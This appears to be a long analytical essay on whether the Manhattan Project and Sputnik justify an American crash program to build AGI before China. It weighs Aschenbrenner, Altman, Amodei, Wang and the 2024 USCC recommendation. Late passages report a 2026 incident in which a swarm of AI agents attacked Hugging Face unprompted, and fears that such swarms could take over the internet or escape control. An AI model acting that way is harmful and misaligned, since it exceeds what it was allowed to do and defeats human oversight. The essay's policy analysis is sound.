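# The Manhattan Project and Sputnik as Arguments for Racing to AGI

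## The Manhattan Project, Sputnik and the argument drawn from them

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, and the United States responded with new agencies, new money for science and education, and eventually the Moon landings. Both episodes now figure in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but the term generally means an AI system at least as good as humans at all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Some people who want the United States to mobilize and build AGI before China does cite the bomb or the satellite as evidence that the country has faced a technological rival before and knows how to respond.

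People compared AI to the Manhattan Project before the current AI boom. In 2019, Martin and Halina wrote in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that calls for a similar crash effort in AI were "thick on the ground". Their examples include Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and Ron Brachman, a former director at the Pentagon's research agency, who thought it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build a system with the competence of a three-year-old. Martin and Halina also link to a January 2014 article about the AI company DeepMind.

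### The bomb, 1939–1945

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in Berlin just before Christmas 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein, with help from the Hungarian émigré physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that the new physics made extremely powerful bombs conceivable. Einstein believed that the German government was backing research in the area and urged Roosevelt to do the same. Roosevelt did not hear the case until October 11, 1939, when the economist Alexander Sachs briefed him and got a noncommittal answer. Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning, and within a week or so Roosevelt had a committee studying uranium.

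According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history (Gosling, 2010), Roosevelt acted because he thought the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with such a weapon. He knew very little about the German program he was hedging against, and the Germans ended the war hardly closer to a bomb than when they began it.

The atomic bomb project grew from a committee into a crash program in 1942. A crash program is a government effort that pursues one technical goal at top priority and puts speed ahead of cost. Roosevelt gave a first approval in January, the Army Corps of Engineers took on the construction, and Roosevelt authorized full-scale plants on December 28. General Leslie Groves ran the work through the Manhattan Engineer District, named for the location of its first headquarters in New York.

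Most of the difficulty lay in making the explosive. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the necessary chain reaction, and separating it from the rest required enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The alternative was plutonium, which the project made in reactors at Hanford, Washington. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Nobody knew which production method would work, so Groves pursued several at full scale and skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first. Breakdowns and long troubleshooting followed. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind magnets for Oak Ridge. By the end of the war, the site was using a seventh of the electricity produced in the country.

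The Congressional Research Service report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) put the Manhattan Project's cost at $2.2 billion over 1942–1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942–1944. In its peak year, the project took 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) used a different price index and got around $30 billion in 2012 dollars. With inflation since those estimates, the cost would be between $30 billion and $45 billion in 2026 dollars.

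Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, also used a once-secret personnel report to study the workforce. The project existed mostly on paper in late 1942 and had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944. But many workers quit or were fired by the contractors, and at Hanford a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month. Counting everyone who passed through, he estimates that about half a million people, or one in every 250 Americans, worked on the bomb before it was used. The great bulk of the Manhattan Project was construction sites and factories, while Los Alamos, which dominates the popular picture, had a couple of thousand people at most at any one time.

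Groves did all this in secret. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about. Many workers learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. Gosling sees the secrecy as a hidden advantage, because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics as long as the White House backed him. The secrecy was less effective against spies, as Soviet intelligence had been receiving information about the project since the summer of 1942.

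The first test came in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered, so the weapon built out of fear of Hitler was used on Japan. On August 6 an American bomber dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, which killed 70,000 people at once and 140,000 by the end of the year. A plutonium bomb killed 40,000 people in Nagasaki on August 9, and the toll reached 70,000 by January. Japan surrendered on August 14. The American monopoly on the weapon lasted four years.

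### Sputnik and the response, 1957–1969

Sputnik 1 was a 183-pound aluminum sphere with a radio that beeped. The NASA historian Launius, in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, thinks the hardware hardly deserved the reaction it got. But the comparison with the American satellite effort, Project Vanguard, was embarrassing, because Vanguard was running late and its first satellite was planned to weigh only about three and a half pounds. On November 3 the Soviets launched a second satellite, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. The White House then invited the press to watch a Vanguard test on December 6, and the rocket rose about three feet and blew up. An Army team put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on January 31, 1958.

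Launius describes the public mood as "hysteria," compares the shock to Pearl Harbor, and writes that the launch created an illusion of a technological gap. A related fear, that the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles, also proved unfounded. But NASA's history of its own origins records that while some Americans went outside to look for the satellite, others stayed in to watch a new television comedy. Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States was ahead in missile programs taken as a whole. President Dwight Eisenhower resisted an all-out effort for prestige, saying in February 1958 that he would rather have a good Redstone, an Army missile, than hit the Moon, because the country had no enemies there.

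Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, was shaken by the launch and also saw that it could hurt a Republican president politically. His hearings, which opened on November 25, 1957, kept the issue in the news for weeks, and the pressure on Eisenhower soon led to two new agencies. The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) on February 7, 1958. Eisenhower signed the act creating NASA on July 29, and it opened on October 1 with about $340 million and 8,240 staff, of whom 8,000 came from an existing aeronautics agency.

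According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk named Stewart McClure suggested after Sputnik's launch that the sponsors of an education bill promote it as a defense measure to improve its chances. They renamed it the National Defense Education Act, and Eisenhower signed it on September 2, 1958. Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* calls the act a modest push toward wider college education, through low-interest loans for undergraduates and fellowships for several thousand graduate students. Over the same period, the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, tripled, and by 1968 it was about twelve times its level before Sputnik.

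In 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space, Congress decided to fund Apollo, the program that landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. Stine gives its cost as $19.4 billion over fourteen fiscal years, or $97.9 billion in 2008 dollars. At its peak, Apollo took 2.2 percent of federal spending and, like the Manhattan Project, 0.4 percent of GDP. Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society puts the cost of the whole lunar effort, including the earlier Gemini flights, at $28 billion, or about $326 billion in 2024 dollars. Part of the difference comes from his price index, which follows NASA's own costs.

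"Sputnik moment" has since become a general term for a rival's visible technical success that people take as a sign that their own country is falling behind and must mobilize. People who invoke it usually ask for broad spending. Education Week (2007) reported that members of both parties invoked Sputnik, fifty years after its launch, as they approved the America COMPETES Act and its billions for math and science teaching.

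### How an argument from precedent works

Someone who argues from precedent claims that an action once had a certain result, that present circumstances are similar to those of the time, and that the same action will therefore have a similar result now. The argument works only if the similarities helped bring about the original result, no difference is large enough to cancel their effect, and the account of the original case is correct. The last condition matters here because some of what people believe about 1945 and 1957 is wrong.

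In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials reasoned from Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu when they took the United States to war in Vietnam. They used these analogies to decide what kind of situation they faced, how high the stakes were and what to do, and then to judge whether the chosen policy would succeed, whether it was right and what might go wrong. A speaker who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI likewise makes claims about the rival, the stakes, the remedy and its prospects, usually without arguing for any of them separately. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommended that officials write down the likenesses and differences before acting on an analogy, and separate what they know about the present case from what is unclear and what they merely presume.

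When energy was the fashionable candidate for a new Manhattan Project, Stine compared the bomb program and Apollo with federal energy research since the oil crises of the 1970s. The bomb program and Apollo each responded to a perceived threat and had a single, easily stated goal, and the government was the customer for the result. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to sell in a market. The government spent $118 billion on it over 35 fiscal years (in 2008 dollars), more than on either of the other two, yet people generally regard the energy programs of the 1970s as less successful. Higher spending therefore cannot explain why the other two did better. Anyone who draws lessons only from the bomb program and Apollo is also selecting cases that succeeded.

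On the same three counts, AGI certainly comes with a sense of threat, but its goal and its customers place it somewhere between the bomb and energy research. Everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after the first bomb test that they had succeeded, whereas Martin and Halina point out that researchers do not agree on how they would recognize general intelligence in a machine. The customers are mixed. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the Pentagon using the same models in its war with Iran that members of the public pay for through chatbot subscriptions.

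Some of Martin and Halina's objections have held up better than others. They argued that physicists had worked out the necessary science by 1942, that the bomb was a tightly constrained engineering problem, that refugees from Europe had concentrated the world's experts in one country, that the scale of funding was unprecedented, and that fear of the Nazis gave everyone a common purpose. They thought AI had none of these advantages. They still seem right that AI experts are dispersed, since the leading researchers work for competing companies. But their point about funding no longer looks right. In 2019 no government's AI plan came near the Manhattan Project in cost, but Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, cites capital spending on AI of up to $9 trillion over the next five years, nearly all of it corporate. That removes one difference between the cases, but it also means that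 anyone who wants a public crash program has to explain what the government would add. AI developers still lack a settled theory of intelligence, but they have made a lot of progress without one, so its absence is weaker evidence against a crash program than it seemed at the time.

In 1939 Americans feared a German bomb program that was making little progress, and in 1957 they feared a gap with the Soviet Union that was largely an illusion. Still, Roosevelt could not see inside the German program, and it was reasonable to insure against the worst given what he knew. An advocate of racing to AGI can say the same about China. But the two cases cannot support the further claim that the rival was about to win. They show that the United States can build very large things quickly when it is frightened, and that its fears can be mistaken.

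The Manhattan Project succeeded in the narrow sense that it delivered working bombs less than three years after Roosevelt's order. Whether it succeeded in a wider sense depends on how one judges the arms race that followed and the use of the bombs on cities, which some of the project's scientists had opposed.

The two precedents also point to different policies. The Manhattan Project supports a single secret program, under military control, to build a single device. A modern version would have to move researchers out of companies and into secured sites. The 1958 response to Sputnik supports nearly the reverse, with public money for schools, universities and laboratories, spread across several agencies and debated in open hearings. Apollo combined features of both. It had one goal and a wartime share of the economy, but it was civilian and televised. Advocates who cite both the Manhattan Project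 and Sputnik should be asked which policy they are proposing.

### The race argument in five premises

Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people expect it to follow AGI, perhaps soon after. Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialized chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. It matters in this debate because governments can count chips and restrict their sale. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it.

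The argument that the United States should mobilize to build AGI before China does then rests on five premises:

1. Whoever has AGI first gains a decisive advantage, a technical lead large enough to overpower or coerce every rival.
2. China is trying to build AGI and could be first.
3. A government program would get the United States there sooner.
4. Whoever builds AGI can control it.
5. No agreement can replace winning.

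The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If being first brings no decisive advantage, coming second is unpleasant but tolerable, and large risks to avoid it are hard to justify. If China is not seriously trying to build AGI first, the United States has no serious rival to beat. If companies would get there just as fast without the government, there is no case for a crash program, whatever the stakes. If the builder cannot control the system, the winner of the race is only the first to lose control. And if a workable agreement is available, the United States would be running these risks unnecessarily. Weakening a premise, for instance by claiming a large advantage instead of a decisive one, also weakens the conclusion.

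People in power already assert parts of this. Ferguson quotes a White House document of March 2026 that makes "global AI dominance" the national strategy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that if the United States does not win in AI, "it's game over". He also quotes Anthropic, a leading American AI company, which wants policymakers to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, largely by tightening controls on chip exports. Anthropic estimates that tighter controls would give the United States about eleven times the compute of China's AI sector. Neither position depends on the idea that a government program would be faster. The White House wants to limit regulation of AI companies, and Anthropic wants to slow China down. So one can believe that the race matters enormously and still see no need for a new Manhattan Project.

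The precedents support some of the five premises better than others, and their best evidence concerns speed. Groves took unproven laboratory processes to full production in less time than a normal company would have needed for the pilot plant, and NASA landed people on the Moon eight years after Congress agreed to fund the effort. The precedents provide much less evidence about whether the builder can control the result, since bombs and rockets can blow up by accident but have no aims of their own.

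The Manhattan Project faced a somewhat similar control problem in November 1942, when the committee overseeing it discovered that the physicist Arthur Compton was building the first experimental reactor in the middle of Chicago without having told them or Groves. The committee worried about a runaway chain reaction in a crowded city. Groves and a group of scientists spent several days reviewing the risk and concluded that it was small, and on December 2 the reactor ran without trouble. They could settle the matter in advance because they had a sound theory and Enrico Fermi's calculations. An advocate who wants to use the bomb as a precedent for controllable AGI has to explain what would provide similar assurance for AGI.

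Ferguson uses the nuclear record to argue for arms control. He compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. He thinks the United States will probably reach AGI before China and that AI could become a weapon of mass destruction. But he expects Chinese leaders who see the same lead to consider striking before it is too late, so he wants Washington to negotiate while it is ahead. He therefore doubts one of the five premises, that China will be first, and rejects another, that no agreement can replace winning.

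## The case for an AGI project made by AI company insiders

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the fullest version of the race argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024. He predicted AGI by about 2027 and a government project to build superintelligence soon after. At OpenAI he had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. According to a course page at Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund that now manages over $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial stake in at least the economic half of his forecast.

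Over the next eight months, the heads of three AI companies also argued in print that the United States must stay ahead, though none asked for a Manhattan Project. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

### From AGI by 2027 to "The Project"

Aschenbrenner starts from trend lines, which he measures in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the chapter summaries that BMann Consulting's *Article* reposts, he estimates that the compute behind the largest models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year. Better algorithms add roughly another half, so effective computing power rises about tenfold each year. He also counts "unhobbling" gains, which let a model better use abilities it already has, for instance by giving a chatbot tools and letting it work alone for longer. In the four years between GPT-2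 and GPT-4, OpenAI's models went from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. If the trends hold for another four years, he expects models that can do an AI researcher's job.

The next step is rapid self-improvement, or an "intelligence explosion". Once a model can do AI research, its owner can run millions of copies at once, and Aschenbrenner thinks they could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This could make a short lead much more important. At AI's ordinary pace of improvement, a country six months behind would have six-month-old technology, a disadvantage it could survive. In an intelligence explosion, six months could separate human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

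Within two months, Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that the 2027 date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The date may still prove too early, but the mechanism looks more plausible than it did then. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems have become better at building their successors. He runs one of the companies involved, but he gives this as a reason to slow down.

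In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991, and might let the leader disarm a rival's nuclear forces. He fears what a dictatorship would do with such power at home as well as abroad. Robotic police and soldiers would never refuse an order, so the coups and uprisings that have ended past dictatorships would no longer be possible. He says his objection doesn't rest on Americans having better values, because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants to keep a world in which people can correct their mistakes.

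He was less certain that China was racing. He conceded that the best Chinese models of 2024 only matched the second tier of American companies, and that the Chinese Communist Party had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean. He argued that it would, for the same reasons he expected Washington to, and that China could then catch up. China could already make adequate AI chips at perhaps two or three times the American cost for the same performance. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centers more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had built roughly as much generating capacity as the entire United States has. The remaining gap was in algorithms, where he thought the American advantage could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger.

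Because the companies have such a large advantage, the threat of a Chinese victory depends heavily on theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner explains that a spy might want either the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model, or the algorithmic secrets, many of which an employee could explain in an hour's conversation. Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected of the AI companies, placed its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offers some hope against the most capable states. According to an indictment, a Google employee got AI code out of the company by pasting it into Apple's note-taking app and saving the notes as PDFs. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would have the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months, by June 2026 at the latest.

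It is hard to tell whether this came true, because a successful theft may never become public. The public evidence points to a different route. In September 2026 American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, by sending huge numbers of requests to American models. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports the agencies' view that the Chinese government may have known. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, doesn't require breaking into a laboratory. Moving researchers to a military site would do little to stop it as long as the companies kept selling access to their models.

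Aschenbrenner also argues for a large lead on safety grounds. Controlling superhuman systems is, in his view, an unsolved problem, and work on it may require a six-month pause in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and stay ahead, but a two-month lead would be too short. He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful" while the race is close. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1980s was stable, he argues, because each side kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead on AGI is decisive, a country could gain a great deal by cheating. So he would offer China a deal only once it is clear that the United States will win, promising noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for China's restraint. His case against a treaty therefore depends on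 his claim that a lead in AGI would be decisive.

He expects all this to lead to what he calls *The Project*. Around 2026 or 2027, he writes, frightening demonstrations of AI will make Washington somber, and officials will ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies will have merged their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress will be spending trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will have moved to a secure location. He expects superintelligence by 2030.

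Aschenbrenner expects the companies in his version of the Manhattan Project to work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, an arrangement he calls "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check on his forecasts, nevertheless describes the plan as the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. That seems a fair description of who would be in charge, even if the companies kept their names and shareholders. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time, since even the vice president didn't know about the original project.

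Aschenbrenner wants a government project mainly because he thinks only the state can keep out Chinese spies, no chief executive should command what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction, and someone has to make wartime decisions about safety. Speed matters less to him. He expects strict security to slow research, but thinks working at 90 percent of full speed and keeping the results is better than having China take everything. He also wants to pool the West's chips and scientists, and compares the possible spending with the bomb program and Apollo at their peaks, when each took a share of GDP that The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* converts to about $100 billion today. But the same article notes that companies had already committed roughly that much a year to Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture.

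This argument is better, but narrower, than the claim that officials would do the research faster. If the problem is theft, the government could protect the companies without running them, and he himself isn't confident that a government project would be competent. He replies that the alternative amounts to hoping for the best.

He also insists that his main claim is "descriptive", meaning that the project is coming whether or not anyone likes it and the open question is how well the government will run it. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls the claim "performative" instead, meaning that he makes a contest for national survival more likely by telling officials that AI is one. The criticism has force, because he also advocates for the project, calling it the only sane option and urging the government to start early. It is less clear how much he has changed official thinking, since American officials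 had plenty of their own reasons to worry about China.

So far, half of Aschenbrenner's political forecast has come true. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", which is close to the mood Aschenbrenner predicted. But The Straits Times read the remark as aimed at Americans who object to data centers near their homes. Fear of China was by then an argument for letting companies build, and the government had not taken them over. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also finds him more accurate about compute and energy than about politics.

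### The atomic scientists and the graphite measurements

Aschenbrenner sees the atomic scientists as a model for people like himself. Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, but most of his colleagues mocked or ignored his warnings. The government was slow even after Einstein's letter. It gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his experiments, after months of delay, and its uranium committee then failed for months to act on a British report that a bomb was feasible. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to follow the same sequence, in which a few people see what is coming, officials fumble the early response, and then the government acts all at once.

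The comparison supports a warning he makes only briefly, that AI researchers are deluded if they expect to control what becomes of their invention. Szilard did more than almost anyone to get the bomb program started, but Groves distrusted him so much that he wanted him interned. In 1945 Szilard circulated a petition against using the bomb on Japan, and it changed nothing. AI researchers who take Szilard as a model should expect to have about as little say in how their work is used.

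The most specific historical claim in *Lock Down the Labs* is that keeping a measurement of graphite secret led Germany to choose the wrong material for its reactors. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium, and the main candidates were graphite and heavy water. In 1940 Fermi measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found that it would work. Szilard begged him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper but reluctantly agreed after further appeals. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement incorrectly and concluded that graphite was useless. With no published American figure to check against, the Germans chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a wrong path that "ultimately doomed" their program. His lesson for AI companies is that withholding one result can decide a race. He takes the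 story from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*.

Fermi did hold back the result and Bothe did make the error, but Mark Walker's history of the German program, *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), gives the error a much smaller role. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out without Fermi's help that impurities had spoiled Bothe's measurement, and he reported this to Army Ordnance, the office in charge. Its officials decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much and that heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway was a better choice.

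Heavy water also worked as a moderator. American scientists had a heavy-water reactor running near Chicago in 1944. The Germans never had enough heavy water, partly because saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked the Norwegian plant that made it. By early 1942, German Army Ordnance had also concluded that nuclear weapons would not arrive in time to affect the war, and Germany never attempted anything like Oak Ridge or Hanford. Its program was probably too small to produce a bomb with either moderator. Fermi's silence may have delayed the Germans somewhat and made graphite look less attractive, but it is hard to see how it decided the outcome.

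Secrecy had a mixed record in the rest of the project too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on fission, inferred that there was a secret program, and wrote to Stalin about it. Soviet spies also got inside the project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* describes a 1944 page of the project's internal history, written by people who still believed that no substantial amount of information had leaked. The project had military guards, censorship and the power to vet everyone on the site, which is most of what Aschenbrenner wants for AGI.

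He could answer that the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build factories after stealing a bomb design, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product. This difference does make theft more serious for AI. But it also means a government project would have to keep secrets better than the Manhattan Project did, and the precedent gives no reason to think it would.

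### Altman, Amodei and Wang

Altman's *Washington Post* article, *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*, appeared in July 2024, seven weeks after *Situational Awareness*. He offered a choice between a democratic vision of AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, and wrote that there was "no third option". He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would rule the world and China's aim of leading the field by 2030. He asked for better security at AI companies, much more infrastructure, a trade policy for exporting American AI, and new international rules. He mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, as one possible model for those rules. His nuclear precedent was therefore an inspection agency, and he did not propose a government crash program. Several of his requests would have helped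 OpenAI's business.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that AI could do, above all in medicine. In a passage on peace and government, he says he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself, so he wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, even a temporary one. It would do this by securing its supply chains, scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would have military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that support it, until its opponents preferred joining to competing. At best, this would bring an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious rival.

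He compares the sharing of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the program President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner makes the same comparison for the deal he would offer other countries, but of the two, only he also uses the Manhattan Project as a model. 1991 is an awkward model for someone who wants a military lead, since the Soviet Union had matched the American nuclear arsenal for years before it collapsed.

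In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. Amodei wrote in response that, because AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become durable, a cautious version of Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion. He told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. He thought this made chip export controls even more important. His fears about China mostly concern its political system. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes him describing the country as "currently autocratic" and as running a high-tech surveillance state, and lists the dangers he has in mind, from biological weapons to billions of armed drones and a worldwide dictatorship.

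Wang made the shortest case. On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America must win the AI war". An accompanying letter called for more federal spending on data and compute, faster use of AI in government agencies, and more energy. The advertisement mentions neither the bomb nor the space race, but Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists, and has mentioned this in talks on AI and war. Two months after the advertisement, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. The paper argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI.

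None of these authors builds his argument on Sputnik. The table shows how each treats the five premises of the race argument and which precedents he uses.

| | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Altman (2024) | Amodei (2024) | Wang (2025) | Amodei (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Being first brings a decisive advantage | Argues at length | Asserts, by quoting Putin | Asserts a weaker form: a lead might last | Implies, by calling it a war | Asserts that China could dominate militarily |
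| 2. China is trying and could be first | Argues that it could, predicts that it will try | Asserts, from China's 2030 goal | Speaks mainly of autocracies in general | Asserts | Asserts, if democracies slow too much |
| 3. A government program would be faster | Argues for one mainly on other grounds | Leaves out; wants infrastructure | Leaves out; wants chip controls and cooperation | Leaves out; wants federal spending | Leaves out; wants evaluators and chip controls |
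| 4. The builder can control AGI | Argues that a long lead makes it feasible | Leaves out | Mostly sets aside | Leaves out | Doubts it at the present pace |
| 5. No agreement can replace winning | Argues; would offer a deal once ahead | Asserts, but wants shared rules | Would offer a deal from strength | Leaves out | Thinks a global deal difficult but wants to try |
| Precedents | Manhattan Project, Apollo's cost, nuclear nonproliferation | IAEA | Atoms for Peace, 1991 | None | Bank supervision |

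The third row matters most for a new Manhattan Project. Only Aschenbrenner makes a case for a government program, and he makes it mainly on grounds other than speed. The company heads want public money, cheap power or limits on Chinese chips, all of which would leave them in charge of their companies. They have an interest in that arrangement, as Aschenbrenner has in a boom in AI investment. But because the company heads don't address the third premise, their talk of winning doesn't support a crash program.

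### A slower pace, with the lead kept

Amodei changed his position on the fourth premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. By September 2026, he was convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI was playing a growing role in building its own successors. He was also swayed by an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

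He proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally their governments would try to reach an understanding with China. By December he had published a second part with proposals for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says these include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

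Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep that lead "as large as possible" to leave room to slow down. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Anthropic makes the same case in its scenarios for 2028, where it says the main task is to avoid squandering the American advantage.

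Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, but Anthropic hopes for a lead over China of only a year or two. Slowing down by as much as he would like could use up the whole lead, unless China slowed down too. This is probably why the third step matters to him even though he doubts it will be easy.

Both governments soon turned the race argument against Amodei. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Trump described calls for his administration to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a Cold War playbook. An essay that tells one government that a rival's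 lead would be a disaster, and also asks the rival to cooperate, will probably draw both responses.

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, raised a more basic objection in *The Race to What?* (2026), published the day after the essay appeared. Amodei had written, in agreement with Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", because Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing" and, even if they avoided those risks, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. Bauschard replies that this is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories, and a country with a better-scoring model still needs minerals, engineers and assembly lines to build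 drones. He argues that a lead is dangerous only if it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if a Chinese system could break into American weapons and American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, and wants it to stay strong enough to deter attack. But he objects to going further and seeking the largest possible lead, because he thinks Beijing could conclude that its chance to act is running out. Amodei's two sentences on the danger don't justify going that far. Aschenbrenner's chapter at least tries to, since an intelligence explosion could turn a few months' lead in software into an advantage in factories and weapons. A defense of Amodei's claim probably has to rely on the same mechanism, which is the runaway self-improvement he wants to prevent.

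Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI which might escape American control would obey Beijing. This is not quite fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and he expects Chinese military dominance only if they keep it. His claim that American companies are carefully preventing these risks is weaker. In the same essay, he reports that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He would also have much less reason to ask American companies to slow down if the claim were true.

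## The 2024 commission's recommendation and what a government program would add

On November 19, 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress for something like the project he had predicted. An AGI program was the first recommendation in its annual report. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American national security. Its twelve members, appointed by congressional leaders of both parties, hold hearings and propose legislation, but they can't spend money or give orders.

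The commission's proposals sometimes lead to bills in Congress. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview with two commissioners, Michael Kuiken credits the commission with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies. He says members of Congress are busy with immediate problems, "the alligators closest to the boat", while the commission tries to look further ahead. Its 2024 recommendation on AGI was one such attempt.

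### What the commission asked for

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that is "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part of this definition describes AGI in the usual sense, but the second comes close to superintelligence, so Congress would need to know which of the two it was funding.

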